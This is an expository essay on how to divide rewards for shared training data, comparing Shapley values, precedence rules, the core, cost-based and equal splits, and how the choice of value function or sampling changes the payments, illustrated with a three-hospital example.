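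Another test in the same paper doesn't compare earlier with later holders either. In it, an organisation bought data over 30 rounds to train a language model further. The three datasets on offer in each round were in the same class, and the baselines were leave-one-out and random choice.

### When B was only later

In *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026) start from the case of copying and write that "all credit should go to the originators". Most people would agree if Hospital B had copied Hospital A's records. But B did not derive its records from A's, and it is much harder to justify paying B nothing just because it treated its own patients a year later.

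Zheng and colleagues (2024) also apply precedence to this harder case. Three contributors supplied hourly traffic counts from July, August and September 2013 to a model that predicts busy hours. The July contributor's payment fell as later months came in under the ordinary Shapley value, but not under the asymmetric value. Zheng and colleagues call the asymmetric result fairer. But the August counts are new observations, and the July contributor has an advantage only because July comes before August. Their appeal to the creators' copyright has some force against a packager who copies, but it doesn't apply to the August contributor.

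#### Reasons to pay the first holder more

The best argument for precedence is that it gives somebody a reason to start. Suppose two hospitals can supply the same information. The first to prepare it must work out how to code the records, at a cost of 4, and the other can then follow the same scheme for 1. Under the Shapley value, each is paid 3 if both join, so the second hospital joins and the first loses 1. Each hospital would therefore rather wait for the other. With precedence, the first hospital gets the full 6, and the second doesn't spend 1 on records that leave the model unchanged. If the second hospital's records were partly new, precedence would still pay it for the new part.

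*Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing* (Chen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gives two more reasons to pay early parties more. A party that joins early risks being rewarded late or not at all, and its example encourages others who are waiting to see whether the project will succeed.

#### Reasons to pay them equally

These arguments support paying for risk and pioneering work, but a group could pay for those directly. They don't show that a hospital deserves 6 for arriving on Monday and nothing for arriving on Tuesday. Chen and colleagues note that hospitals take different amounts of time to standardise their records and obtain patients' consent. B may have been slower because it sought consent more carefully.

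A large prize for being first also encourages contributors to race. A and B could spend much of the 6 on speed, or submit records before checking them, while the group only gets the information a few days earlier.

Paying the first holder more could be considered a fair lottery if A and B are equally likely to be first, since each can then expect 3, its Shapley value. *Participation Incentives in Online Cooperative Games* (2025) describes this property, called Shapley-Fairness, for rules that pay players as they arrive. But a large hospital with its own data staff will usually finish before a small one, so paying the first holder more favours hospitals that already have more resources.

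Precedence is even harsher when the hospitals pay each other. Under Nguyen and colleagues' rule, each party receives a net payment of nφᵢ − v(N). Replacing B's Shapley value of 3 with 0 makes B pay 12 for a model worth only 6 more than its own, so B would do better to train alone. A milder version applies precedence only to C's payments, so that C pays A 6 and B nothing. B then pays C 6 for an improvement worth 6 and gains nothing by joining.

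#### Paying for the head start

A group could instead pay A for the time when it was the only holder. Suppose a buyer pays 6 a year for two years, and B joins for the second year. Splitting each year's payment by Shapley value gives A 3 in the first year and 1.5 in the second. Over the two years, A gets 4.5, B gets 1.5 and C gets 6. The group would need a record of who took part each year, but it would not have to decide who deserves priority.

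A similar method from Chen and colleagues treats each period as a separate collaboration and takes a weighted average of the results. Another of theirs discounts joint gains according to how late the last member needed for them joined. Both are meant to ensure that a party never loses by joining earlier and never gets less than its own data are worth. The proofs require that merging separate coalitions never reduces their total value, which is not true of A and B. For overlapping data, they therefore value a coalition by what the full group would lose without it.

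With that change, hospital A's records have no value without B's, because the full group would still have B's if A left. If B joins one period late and the two periods count equally, A and B each get 1.5 and C gets 6. A earns no more than B, and it loses half its payment because B was late. Similarly, in their experiments, when one party joined later, the rewards of the other two also fell because they had benefited from its data for less time.

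Paying each newcomer the value it adds can also encourage delay. If a model needs data from both X and Y, whoever arrives last gets everything. *Fair Incentives for Early Arrival in 0-1 Cooperative Games* (2025) describes a remedy that pays the first of the essential players instead. *Participation Incentives in Online Cooperative Games* notes that later players may then have no reason to join.

### Who sets the order, and on what evidence

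In the 2025 paper by Zheng, Huang and colleagues, the market's operator must declare the precedence before anyone can calculate payments. They suggest relying on records that others can audit, such as links from derivative data to their sources, logs of the services performed, timestamps and saved versions of the model. The operator should fix the order before seeing the resulting payments. They also note that an operator may supply data or services itself, and would then be making decisions that affect its own pay.

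Their test for precedence is whether one contribution was needed to produce another. Under this test A and B are equals, because B's records would exist without A's. A and B would still get 3 each if the group trained one model on all the records at once.

When a model is trained in stages, contributors with identical data can be paid differently. Zheng, Huang and colleagues describe two contributors with the same examples. One contributor's examples are used in the first stage and add 5 points of performance, while the other's are used in the second and add 1. The proposed rule pays them 5 and 1, even if the second contributor's data would also have added 5 at the start. Neither contributor copied the other, and if the operator chose whose examples to use first, that choice determined who was paid more.

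If payment depends on who held the information first, the group must decide which date counts. A might have treated its patients first, B might have finished cleaning its records first, and both might have joined the group on the same day. Dates are also easy to manipulate, and Zheng, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent this. If an impostor obtains C's records and registers them a day before C does, the ordinary Shapley value gives each of them 3, but a rule based on registration dates gives the impostor 6 and C nothing.

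When the evidence is uncertain, the operator can average the payments over the possible orders. If there is a 70% chance that A came first, A gets 4.2 and B gets 1.8. If the operator knows only that the chance is between 40% and 90%, A's payment lies between 2.4 and 5.4. The width of that range is the width of the probability range multiplied by the value of the overlap, here 0.5 × 6 = 3. Better records therefore matter only where the data overlap or complement each other. If nobody has any idea who came first, the operator can use even odds, and A and B get 3 each, which is the Shapley value.

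Priority can also be a matter of degree. Lee, Tang and colleagues point out that the NeurIPS conference counts papers that appeared before 1 March 2026 as prior work and later ones as concurrent, though two papers posted a day apart have almost the same claim to priority. Their rule makes an order that breaks a precedence less likely instead of forbidding it. If ω is the strength of A's claim to come before B, and β is how much importance the group gives such claims, A comes before B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βω)). When βω is 0, the hospitals get 3, 3 and 6. When it is 1, they get about 4.4, 1.6 and 6, and as it grows, the division approaches 6, 0 and 6.

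Lee, Tang and colleagues say that no later test can show which β is right, because β expresses the evaluator's preference. They recommend reporting the payments for a range of β values. Their earlier paper suggests changing one precedence at a time to see which claims most need checking. In a test with 12 personal characteristics used to predict income, most single changes moved the results by less than 5%, but a few moved them much more. For the hospitals, the claim to check is the precedence between A and B. If nobody can support it, Zheng, Huang and colleagues recommend going back to the ordinary Shapley value.

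## Other standards: stability, market price, cost and equality

If nobody can show who held the information first and the hospitals go back to payments of 3, 3 and 6, A can still object that its own model is worth 6, twice its payment. The *core* is the set of ways to share v(N) that rule out such objections by giving each coalition S at least v(S) in total, so that no coalition could do better by leaving.

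When a buyer pays 12 for the hospitals' model, the core is empty, because A, B and C can each claim 6, for a total of 18. The core is empty whenever the parties' separate values add up to more than v(N), so overlap in their data usually rules out a stable division.

The *least core* relaxes the condition by letting every coalition fall short of its value by up to an amount e, where e is as small as possible. In the hospital example, A must get at least 6 − e. B and C together must get at least 12 − e, which leaves at most e for A, so e must be at least 3. With e = 3, A gets exactly 3, B gets 3 for the same reason, and C gets 6. These are also the Shapley values. The two rules still agree if k hospitals hold A's information, since each then gets 6/k and C gets 6. But e rises with k, reaching 5.4 for ten hospitals, so the division becomes less stable.

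The core and the Shapley value disagree when a model is worthless unless it is at least as good as the one A and C train together. The core then contains only one division, which gives all 12 to C. B and C can reach 12 without A, so they have no reason to leave A anything. A and C can likewise reach 12 without B. The Shapley value gives 2 each to A and B, and 8 to C.

### The case for the core in data valuation

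Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, argue that researchers adopted the Shapley value too quickly. They write that payments meant to be plausible in a competitive market should give no group of suppliers a reason to withdraw. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) interprets core payments as the prices a buyer must pay to keep the data available. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) prefers the least core for paying creators whose work contributes to AI-generated content, because it limits how far any group of creators can be underpaid.

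The least core can contain many divisions, so Yan and Procaccia choose the most equal one, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared payments. This division satisfies all the Shapley axioms except linearity. They see little loss in giving up linearity, since one can score a model on the whole test set at once instead of adding up scores for each test case.

That works for test cases but not for separate buyers. In the earlier example, one buyer pays 1 for a model that needs clinics X and Y, and another pays 1 for a model that needs Y and Z. If the clinics settle the sales separately, the rule gives Y ½ from each sale, or 1 in total. If they settle them together, equal shares are also in the core, so the rule gives each clinic ⅔. Y would therefore insist on separate contracts, and X and Z would insist on a joint one.

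Yan and Procaccia also tested the least core experimentally. They ranked training examples by value, removed them 5% at a time, and retrained the model. With a limited computing budget, the least core identified important examples much better than the Shapley methods on artificial data and slightly better on photographs of dogs and fish. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*, repeated the work. The least core was again better at finding the most valuable examples, though on the photographs by only about half a percentage point of accuracy. It was no better at finding the least valuable ones, and a Shapley method detected mislabelled examples about 50% better.

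Later results are also mixed. In the 2024 paper, the least core did better on some datasets, and the Shapley value did better on a dataset of people's judgements of chatbots. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) found that a new least-core method beat the Shapley value in nearly all its comparisons.

Like the earlier tests of data selection, these tests provide little evidence about whether the payments are fair. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado raise a more basic doubt about payments under either rule, because most individual examples have values close to zero and, as Wang and Jia also found, a second run can reorder many of them. The least core's computing advantage matters little for three hospitals, because they form only seven coalitions.

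#### Stability when the model can be copied

If the hospitals keep the model for themselves, each member of a coalition can have a copy. A and C together can have two copies worth 12 each, for a total of 24, and all three hospitals can have copies worth a total of 36. A division is now stable as long as A and B each get between 6 and 12 and C gets the rest.

This range is wide. It includes giving everyone the full model with no payments, which leaves each hospital with 12, and the 9, 9 and 18 that result from Nguyen and colleagues' payment rule. It even includes 6, 6 and 24, where A and B gain nothing from joining. A sale cannot meet the stability standard, and when the hospitals swap models, the standard rules out few outcomes.

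### Joining in the right order

The core concerns only the final division, not whether the parties would join one by one on the terms offered. Lim (2026), in *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths*, studies a group that pays each newcomer its marginal contribution on arrival, as in the usual explanation of the Shapley value. A party invited to join can accept or let another go first, but everyone joins in the end.

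The model worth 12 in the earlier case needs the records of both X and Y. The last to join gets everything, so whoever is invited first would rather wait. The Shapley division of 6 each is still in the core, because neither can earn anything alone. Lim proves that this conflict arises in every game where marginal contributions never fall as the group grows and sometimes rise. In these games the Shapley division is stable, but the payments that lead to it give someone a reason to delay joining.

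Changing when the group pays solves this problem. If X joins first and the group pays X and Y 6 each when Y arrives, neither gains by waiting. Lim shows that such payments can produce any division that pays out the full amount, if the group can sometimes ask earlier members to return money.

The three hospitals have the reverse problem. A receives 6 if it joins before B and 0 if it joins after, so it has no reason to wait. Lim proves that no party has a reason to wait whenever the parties' data have diminishing returns. The hospitals would therefore join willingly on terms that give them 3, 3 and 6 on average, although that division is unstable.

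Lim also considers a simpler rule, under which existing members share equally whatever the newcomer doesn't receive. If the model needs data from both X and Y, and Z's data are useless, the version of this rule closest to the Shapley payments gives X and Y 5.5 each and Z 1. Nobody has a reason to delay joining, but X and Y could leave and share 12 instead of 11. Paying Z also breaks the null player axiom, so a group that uses this rule needs a separate reason to do so.

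### The buyer as a player

The case for the core assumes that A could get 6 by leaving. With only one buyer, this is doubtful, because if A leaves, the buyer can get the full model from B and C and has no use for A's records. The 6 is what A's records would be worth to the buyer if A were the only seller.

One way to allow for this is to treat the buyer as a player. A coalition is then worth v only if it includes the buyer, and otherwise worth nothing, since the hospitals in this example have no use for the model. A adds 6 only if it arrives after the buyer and before B, which happens in one sixth of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1, and so is B's. C adds 6 whenever it arrives after the buyer, which happens in half of the orders, so C gets 3. The buyer keeps the remaining 7.

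| Rule | A | B | C | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, sellers only | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Shapley value, buyer included | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Core, buyer included | 0 | 0 | 0 to 6 | 6 to 12 |

The core is no longer empty. The buyer, B and C can produce 12 without A, so A gets nothing, and B gets nothing for the same reason. C can get anything up to 6, depending on how well it bargains. In general, no seller in the core can be paid more than its leave-one-out value, because otherwise the buyer and the other sellers would do better without it.

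Including the buyer also changes how the payment depends on the number of holders. When only the sellers are players, the holders of A's information get 6 in total, however many there are. When the buyer is also a player, they get 3 in total if there is one holder, 2 if there are two and about 0.55 if there are ten, and the buyer keeps the rest. A and B would therefore gain by selling through a single agent, which would raise their combined Shapley value from 2 to 3 and let them receive up to 6 in the core.

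#### When one person's data reveal another's

When sellers are individuals, one person's data can lower the price of another's in a second way, by revealing the other's private information. Suppose a brother and sister carry the same inherited health risk. Each would want 4 for revealing it, and the information is worth 6 to a buyer. The buyer pays the brother 4 for his genetic record, which also reveals his sister's risk. She now has little left to protect and will sell her own record for almost nothing.

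The siblings have lost 8 in privacy and received about 4. The buyer has gained about 2, so the sale goes ahead although it does more harm than good. If the siblings had negotiated together, they would have refused anything under 8. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Dirk Bergemann, each with different colleagues, have modelled markets for personal data with this kind of spillover. In such markets, a low price doesn't show that people care little about their privacy, because others may have already given the information away.

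#### Is a price set by competition fair?

The best argument for the competitive price is that, like precedence, it discourages spending on a second copy of information the group already has.

Like a marginal product, the market price helps in deciding what data to collect next, but it is a weaker reason to pay A and B nothing for records they have already supplied. The price depends on how many separate owners there are as well as how useful the information is, so it would rise if A and B merged. Hospitals that expect to be paid nothing may also decide not to prepare any records.

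Who benefits from the competition also matters. A and B might willingly accept a low price from a public health service, since that leaves it more money for patients. But if the buyer is a company that charges hospitals for the finished model, A and B could end up paying a high price for it after selling their records for nothing.

### Costs, privacy and need

None of these rules accounts for the cost of collecting the data. Suppose preparing the records costs A 1, B 4 and C 2. With Shapley payments of 3, 3 and 6, A makes 2, C makes 4 and B loses 1. Subtracting the members' costs from each coalition's value v doesn't help, because additivity then gives every hospital its old payment minus its own cost, so B still loses 1.

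The group could first repay all the costs, which total 7, and then divide the remaining 5 in proportion to the Shapley values. A would get 2.25, B 5.25 and C 4.5. B would get the most because its records were the most expensive, even though the group did not need them. A rule like this gives hospitals a reason to overspend or to exaggerate their costs.

The calculation works better if the hospitals agree before spending anything, because each coalition can then choose whose records to prepare. A and C would prepare theirs, B wouldn't, and the model would bring in 9 after costs. The Shapley value of this new game leaves A with 4, B with 1 and C with 4. B gets 1 without preparing any records because it could have replaced A at a higher cost. Paying B this amount is cheaper than paying for records that nobody needs.

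#### Sharing the work when costs differ

*Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies parties that collect data to estimate the same quantities and share the results without paying each other. Each party tries to minimize its *penalty*, the error of its estimate plus the cost of its own data. When there is one quantity to estimate, a party working alone has a penalty of 2σ√c, where c is the cost of one measurement and σ is the standard deviation of the measurements.

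In one of the paper's examples, σ is 10 and three parties have costs of 0.033, 0.066 and 0.1 per measurement. Working alone, they would have penalties of about 3.6, 5.1 and 6.3. The total penalty is lowest when the party with the lowest cost collects all the data. By the paper's formulas, that party would collect about 95 measurements instead of the 55 it would collect alone. Its penalty would rise to 4.2, and the others' would fall to about 1.0 each. The party with the best equipment or the easiest access would therefore lose by joining.

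Clinton and colleagues therefore add the condition that no party may end up worse off than it would be working alone. In the example, the cheapest party would then collect about 71 measurements and the next cheapest about 7. The three penalties would be 3.6, 1.7 and 1.3. The party that does nearly all the work would gain nothing over working alone. Clinton and colleagues recognise this as unfair and show that their scheme can use ideas from bargaining theory to divide the work more equally.

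The scheme must also get the parties to report honestly. It does this by comparing each party's data with the others', which requires enough data from several parties, including some for whom collecting is expensive. This raises the total penalty. In the worst case, the total can exceed the lowest one that leaves nobody worse off by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of parties, and Clinton and colleagues prove that no scheme can avoid this. They also assume that everyone's costs are public. Hospitals' costs usually aren't, so a hospital could avoid some of the work by claiming high costs.

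#### Who bears the loss and who needs the money

A hospital's accounts leave out some costs, such as the loss of privacy when it shares patients' records. Patients bear most of that loss, but the payment goes to the hospital. Counting privacy as part of hospital A's costs would raise A's payment without compensating the patients, unless A passed the money on.

Need is also absent from v. Paying according to need can reduce the total impact when the reward is a fixed budget. In an example from Bei and colleagues, a funder has $200,000 for five research proposals. If the funder tries to make the least successful project as successful as possible, the least productive proposal gets $88,600 and the most productive gets $8,900. The total impact is 444, compared with 764 for equal grants, 947 for the division closest to the Shapley values and 1,310 for funding only the two best proposals.

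Models can be copied, so need supports free copies much more strongly than it supports larger shares of a buyer's money.

### Equal shares and equal models

The simplest division is an equal split, which gives each hospital 4 of the buyer's 12. Nobody has to train models for different coalitions, agree on a test set or decide whose information came first. But a hospital that submits an empty file gets the same as C. A party can also easily gain by joining under two names, which would give A 6 and leave B and C with 3 each. Equal shares therefore suit a small group whose members know each other and have made similar efforts.

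Giving every member the same model avoids part of this problem, because a copy for a useless member costs almost nothing. The group can also split the costs equally. With the costs above, each hospital gets a model worth 12 and pays a third of the total cost of 7, which leaves it with about 9.7, much more than it would have alone.

But A and C could do better still without B. Their costs are only 3, so each would be left with 10.5. The arrangement is unstable because it shares the cost of records that the others don't need. If B has already incurred its costs, the group could give B the model without sharing those costs, and then A and C would have no reason to exclude B.

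### How neutral observers divide a joint reward

Some of these disagreements depend on what people regard as fair, which researchers can test. de Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, asked people at Brown University to divide money among three others. The participants knew how much each pair of recipients and all three together could earn, and that no recipient could earn anything alone. The participants' own pay did not depend on how they divided the money.

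The experiment had three versions. In the first, the three recipients answered quiz questions to earn the items that determined the groups' values. In the second, they received the same items at random. In the third, participants divided the fee of three imaginary musicians. Each participant saw seven cases. de Clippel and Rozen excluded 12 people who divided the money unequally even when all three recipients were interchangeable, which left 274.

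In one case, as in the hospitals' all-or-nothing model, C is essential and either A or B can supply the rest. The table shows the average answers, scaled to add up to 12.

| Division | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Observers, musicians | 2.7 | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| Observers, random items | 3.3 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| Observers, quiz | 3.4 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Equal shares | 4 | 4 | 4 |

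On average, the observers thought the essential party should get more, but much less than the core would give it. Across all cases, their average answers were close to a mixture of the Shapley value and equal shares. The weight on the Shapley value was 0.37 both in the quiz version and with random items, and 0.61 for the musicians. Earning the items made almost no difference, though this may be because participants didn't know how hard the quiz was.

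The average answers generally respected symmetry and additivity and gave more to recipients who contributed more, but they clearly broke the null player axiom. When two recipients could earn $60 and the third added nothing, the third received $11.34 on average in the quiz version. This is surprising because theorists have mostly argued about additivity.

d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, found less support for additivity. They recruited participants online and used games in which the players could also earn something alone, as hospitals can. After exclusions, the two experiments had 75 and 74 participants, who divided 60 pieces of gold among three video game players.

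About 87% of the relevant answers treated interchangeable players equally, but only 11% gave nothing to a player who added nothing. Participants also gave much more weight to what a player could earn alone than the Shapley value does. When two players had equal Shapley values but one could earn more alone, most answers favoured that player. The mixture found by de Clippel and Rozen no longer fitted the answers. Some of the equal divisions may reflect the setting, since one participant explained that players of such games usually split their winnings evenly.

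These results weaken one of Yan and Procaccia's arguments. They cite earlier studies in which the core predicted how people divided money in markets, and infer that people see it as fair. But people who bargain for themselves may accept a division only because they have no better offer. The neutral observers were not bargaining for themselves, and their answers were far from the core.

Popular judgements don't settle what A and B deserve, and these participants were dividing small sums among strangers. But de Clippel and Rozen's approach could help a group attracted to both equality and the Shapley value. The group could ask outsiders to divide a few invented rewards in a similar setting and work out the weight from their answers. The three hospitals would get about 3.6, 3.6 and 4.7 with a weight of 0.37, and 3.4, 3.4 and 5.2 with a weight of 0.61. Since all three hospitals are worth 6 alone,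 d'Eon and Larson's findings suggest that observers might choose something even closer to 4 each.

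## How the choice of value function moves the payments

In these experiments, the researchers told the observers what every group of recipients could earn. For hospitals, someone has to decide what a model trained on each coalition's records would be worth, and every payment rule so far takes these values, v, as given. The axioms constrain only how payments follow from v, so the Shapley value would still be efficient, symmetric and additive if v were chosen at random.

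In the three-hospital example, a model that has learned only half of the information is worth 6, and the full model is worth 12. If the half-informed model is instead worth h and the full model is still worth 12, the Shapley value gives A and B (12 + h)/6 each, and C gets 8 − h/3.

| Value h of a half-informed model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
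| 9 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Close to 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The records, the models and their order of quality are the same in every row. A and B gain from a score that gives weak models more credit, and C gains from one that gives them less. If the hospitals pay each other under the rule of Nguyen and colleagues, A's net payment ranges from nearly 6 to nearly zero, depending on the score.

### Accuracy, information and revenue

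The usual choice for v is accuracy on a shared *validation set* of held-back cases. Accuracy is close to what people want from the model, but someone has to pick the cases. Sim and colleagues (2020) describe two private hospitals that pool records to predict diabetes. One mainly wants accurate predictions for women and the other for young patients, so neither has reason to accept the other's mix of test patients. Suppose the two hospitals' Shapley values are 10 and 2 when all the test cases are the first hospital's preferred patients, and 2 and 10 when they are all the second's. If a share s of the test cases comes from the first group and the rest from the second, the first hospital gets 2 + 8s. Raising s from 50% to 60% moves 0.8 of the total 12 from the second hospital to the first.

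Preparing an agreed test set also takes care. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to the test cases, as a hospital might to protect its patients, and left the training data unchanged. Their model classified each case by its nearest training examples, which makes Shapley values quick to compute. As the noise grew, the values moved towards zero and fewer were positive, because the noise gave test cases different neighbours and so credited different training examples. Scaling payments to a fixed budget would cancel out uniform shrinkage, but not changes of sign or order. The paper's correction restores the original spread of the values and the original share of positive ones, but it takes both from the values on the clean test set, so anyone who can compute the correction could use those values instead.

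*Information gain* needs no test set. Sim and colleagues define the value of a coalition S as

v(S) = H(θ) − H(θ | D_S).

Here θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D_S is the coalition's data. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so v(S) is the amount by which the data reduce uncertainty about the parameters. v(S) is never negative and never falls when a party joins. If the parties' data are independent of each other once the parameters are known, v(S) also has diminishing returns, so the value of two datasets together is never more than the sum of their separate values.

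The third candidate is revenue, or what someone would pay for the model. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, consider it promising because v would then mean what it means in game theory, the reward a coalition could obtain on its own. But the group has to estimate what buyers would have paid for models that were never sold.

The candidates treat overlap differently. Suppose A and B have each measured the effect of one drug on 15 patients, and C has measured another drug on 15 patients. If the initial uncertainty about a drug's average effect is as large as the variation between patients, x patients provide ½ log₂(1 + x) bits of information. That makes 2 bits for 15 patients and about 2.5 for 30. Suppose also that 15 patients are enough to predict correctly whether a drug helps, and that the only buyer wants a model that covers both drugs.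 With the payments scaled to 12, the Shapley values are:

| Value function | What B's records add once A's are in | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | nothing | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Information gain | about a quarter of their value alone | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Revenue | nothing | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Information gain favours A and B because more patients always reduce uncertainty, even after the predictions have stopped changing. That can be an advantage or a drawback, depending on whether the extra certainty is useful. Information gain also counts knowledge that nobody needs. For standard regression models it depends only on the inputs, as Sim and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper, so a hospital that recorded every outcome wrongly would earn as much as one that recorded them correctly. Duplicates raise information gain only because the calculation treats each copy as a new patient, which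 violates the independence condition.

Using revenue as the value function can reduce payments for overlapping data more if the market also uses revenue to decide whose data to buy. Joseph, Song and Chaudhury (2026), in *Fair Revenue Distribution in Data Markets*, note that the most profitable selection may include only one of several datasets of similar quality, so the other owners earn nothing. They therefore add a fairness constraint on the sellers' pay. Finding the best solution is then computationally hard, but they give an efficient method that approximates both the revenue and fairness goals, with a guarantee that weakens slowly as the problem grows.

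### Two good scores can reverse the order

Parties who agree on the test cases still have to agree on how to mark the answers. One alternative to accuracy is the F1 score, which is common when positive cases are rare. It combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that the model finds. Tamine, Heymann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, valued the training examples in eight public datasets under both scores and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. Four of the eight datasets show the range:

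| Dataset | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Titanic passengers | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |

With the Shapley value, examples in the credit data that ranked high under accuracy tended to rank low under F1. Rankings from the Banzhaf value changed less between the two scores on seven of the eight datasets. The Banzhaf value gives most weight to medium-sized coalitions, and on the Titanic data the quantities behind the two scores agreed best for coalitions of that size. Tamine and colleagues conclude that when defensible scores disagree this much, the values are not a reliable guide to what the data are worth.

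### Choices that leave the final model unchanged

Diehl and Wilson go further and vary v without changing the final model at all. They split v into a learning algorithm, which turns a coalition's data into a model, and a score for that model. The task itself settles only what the algorithm does with all the data. They examine three kinds of ambiguity in the rest:

- Tiny coalitions. An ordinary regression with 100 variables has no unique solution when a coalition has fewer than 100 records. The analyst can switch to another method for such coalitions or score them as if they had no data. One software package for data valuation ignores coalitions of fewer than five records by default.
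- Monotone changes of the score. Any increasing function of a score ranks the models in the same order. Mean squared error and its square root always pick the same model, but they give different marginal contributions, as the different values of h did for the hospitals.
- The relative cost of errors. Diehl and Wilson use the *net benefit*, T(S) − [p/(1 − p)] × F(S), where T and F are the model's true-positive and false-positive rates. The setting p says how bad a false alarm is. At p = 0.5 the two rates count equally, and at p = 0.6 false positives count 1.5 times as much.

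They tested these choices one at a time on three classification and two regression tasks from a collection of benchmarks, favouring data about medical and social outcomes. The models were simple logistic and ridge regressions. They varied the size below which a coalition counts as untrained, up to 10% of the dataset. For the regression tasks, they switched between mean squared error and its square root. For the classification tasks, they tried 100 values of p between 0.5 and 0.6.

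Diehl and Wilson found that most contributors' Shapley payouts were sensitive to choices about the value function in every dataset. In the credit data, the median contributor's payout changed by about 5 times the average payout between the least and the most favourable treatment of tiny coalitions, and some changed by up to 15 times the average. Diehl and Wilson also drew 100 random groups, each with 10% of the records, and found that gains and losses did not simply cancel out within a group.

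The choice of v also changed the records' rankings. Across all the datasets and all three kinds of choice, between 2% and 5% of the records were in the bottom 10% under one version of v and outside it under another. Someone who removes the lowest-valued tenth of a dataset would keep or discard these records depending on a setting that doesn't affect the final model. When the treatment of tiny coalitions changed, the Banzhaf value's rankings were much steadier than the Shapley value's, because the Banzhaf value gives those coalitions little weight. Under the other two choices, the two values' rankings were about equally unstable.

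The figures of 5 and 15 are a poor guide to payments between hospitals. Each contributor in these experiments supplied a single record, so a tiny coalition had almost no data to learn from. A single hospital usually has enough records to train some model, so the question of how to score a useless model hardly arises. The other two ambiguities apply fully to hospitals.

Leave-one-out values avoid part of the problem. They use only the full group and the groups with one party missing, so how the value function treats tiny coalitions doesn't affect them, and a monotone change of the score can't alter their ranking. They also require training only n + 1 models. In the hospital example, however, they result in a payment of 0 for A and B.

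### Choosing v to favour somebody

Whoever calculates the values can favour somebody without falsifying anything, unlike contributors who cheat with false data or extra names. Diehl and Wilson prove that, for any chosen group, a biased valuator can with high probability find a version of v that comes close to maximising the group's total value. The number of models to train grows only polynomially with the number of records, whereas an exact calculation needs exponentially many. The proofs assume that scores stay within a fixed range, as accuracy does.

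If there is a short list of acceptable scores, the valuator calculates the values under each one and keeps the best. Checking every option takes more work for tiny coalitions, because each size may have its own treatment. Three acceptable treatments for each of ten sizes make 59,049 combinations. But a group's total value is a sum with one term for each coalition size, so the valuator can choose the best treatment for each size separately and compare only 30 options.

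The weight given to errors is the easiest choice to exploit. By linearity, a group's total is a straight line in p/(1 − p), so it is highest at one end of the permitted range, and two calculations are enough to find which. Suppose clinic X's records raise the true-positive rate by 10 points and the false-positive rate by 4, while clinic Y's raise the true-positive rate by 5 and lower the false-positive rate by 1. At p = 0.5, each clinic's net benefit is 6, and they split a payment of 12 equally. At p = 0.6, the net benefits are 4 and 6.5, so X gets 4.6 and Y gets 7.4, and an audit of the arithmetic would find no mistake in either split.

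Data preparation can change the values before any training begins. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, deleted some entries from nine data tables and filled the gaps with 12 common methods. The values changed even for records with nothing missing. In a survey of contraceptive use, the Shapley values computed after two of these methods had a rank correlation of only 0.32. Naggita and LaChance warn that buyers who control such steps could push down the prices paid to data owners. In the same survey, women with many children, who were rare in the data, often had lower values. A score averaged over all test cases gives little weight to accuracy on a small group, so a hospital that serves such a group could earn less even if its patients need the model most.

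### When equal parties get unequal estimates

An honest valuator with an agreed v can still pay different amounts to parties that contribute equally. The number of coalitions doubles with each extra party, so large groups have to estimate their Shapley values from a sample of the arrival orders. In the hospital example, A's estimate is 6 times the share of sampled orders in which A arrives before B. With ten random orders, A and B get equal estimates only about a quarter of the time, and A's estimate is typically off by about 0.95 from its true value of 3.

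Sampling thus breaks symmetry, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*, showed by duplicating training examples and comparing the estimates for each pair. They replace exact fairness with a weaker guarantee that has two error settings, ε₁ and ε₂, and a probability δ. Each party gets a margin of ε₁ × |φᵢ| + ε₂. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following hold together:

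- A party that contributes nothing gets an estimate within ε₂ of zero.
- Two parties with equal Shapley values get estimates that differ by no more than their two margins combined.
- A party that contributes more than another is never behind it by more than the two margins.

If ε₁ is 0.05 and ε₂ is 0.1, A and B each have a margin of 0.25, so their estimates may differ by up to 0.5. Zhou and colleagues' general bound requires about 8,600 sampled orders to guarantee this with 95% probability. A standard normal approximation suggests that about 550 would be enough, so the bound is very conservative.

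Their more practical idea is to take more samples where the estimates are least certain. C adds 6 in every order, so a few samples settle its value and the rest can go to A and B. In their tests with duplicated examples, this method produced fewer unequal pairs than ordinary sampling. In another test, where ten parties each held 100 hotel reviews and v was information gain, the average error was about 3.5% with ordinary sampling and 1.2% with their method. But each method evaluated marginal contributions 1,300 times, while ten parties form only 1,023 coalitions, so a group of that size could calculate the exact values instead.

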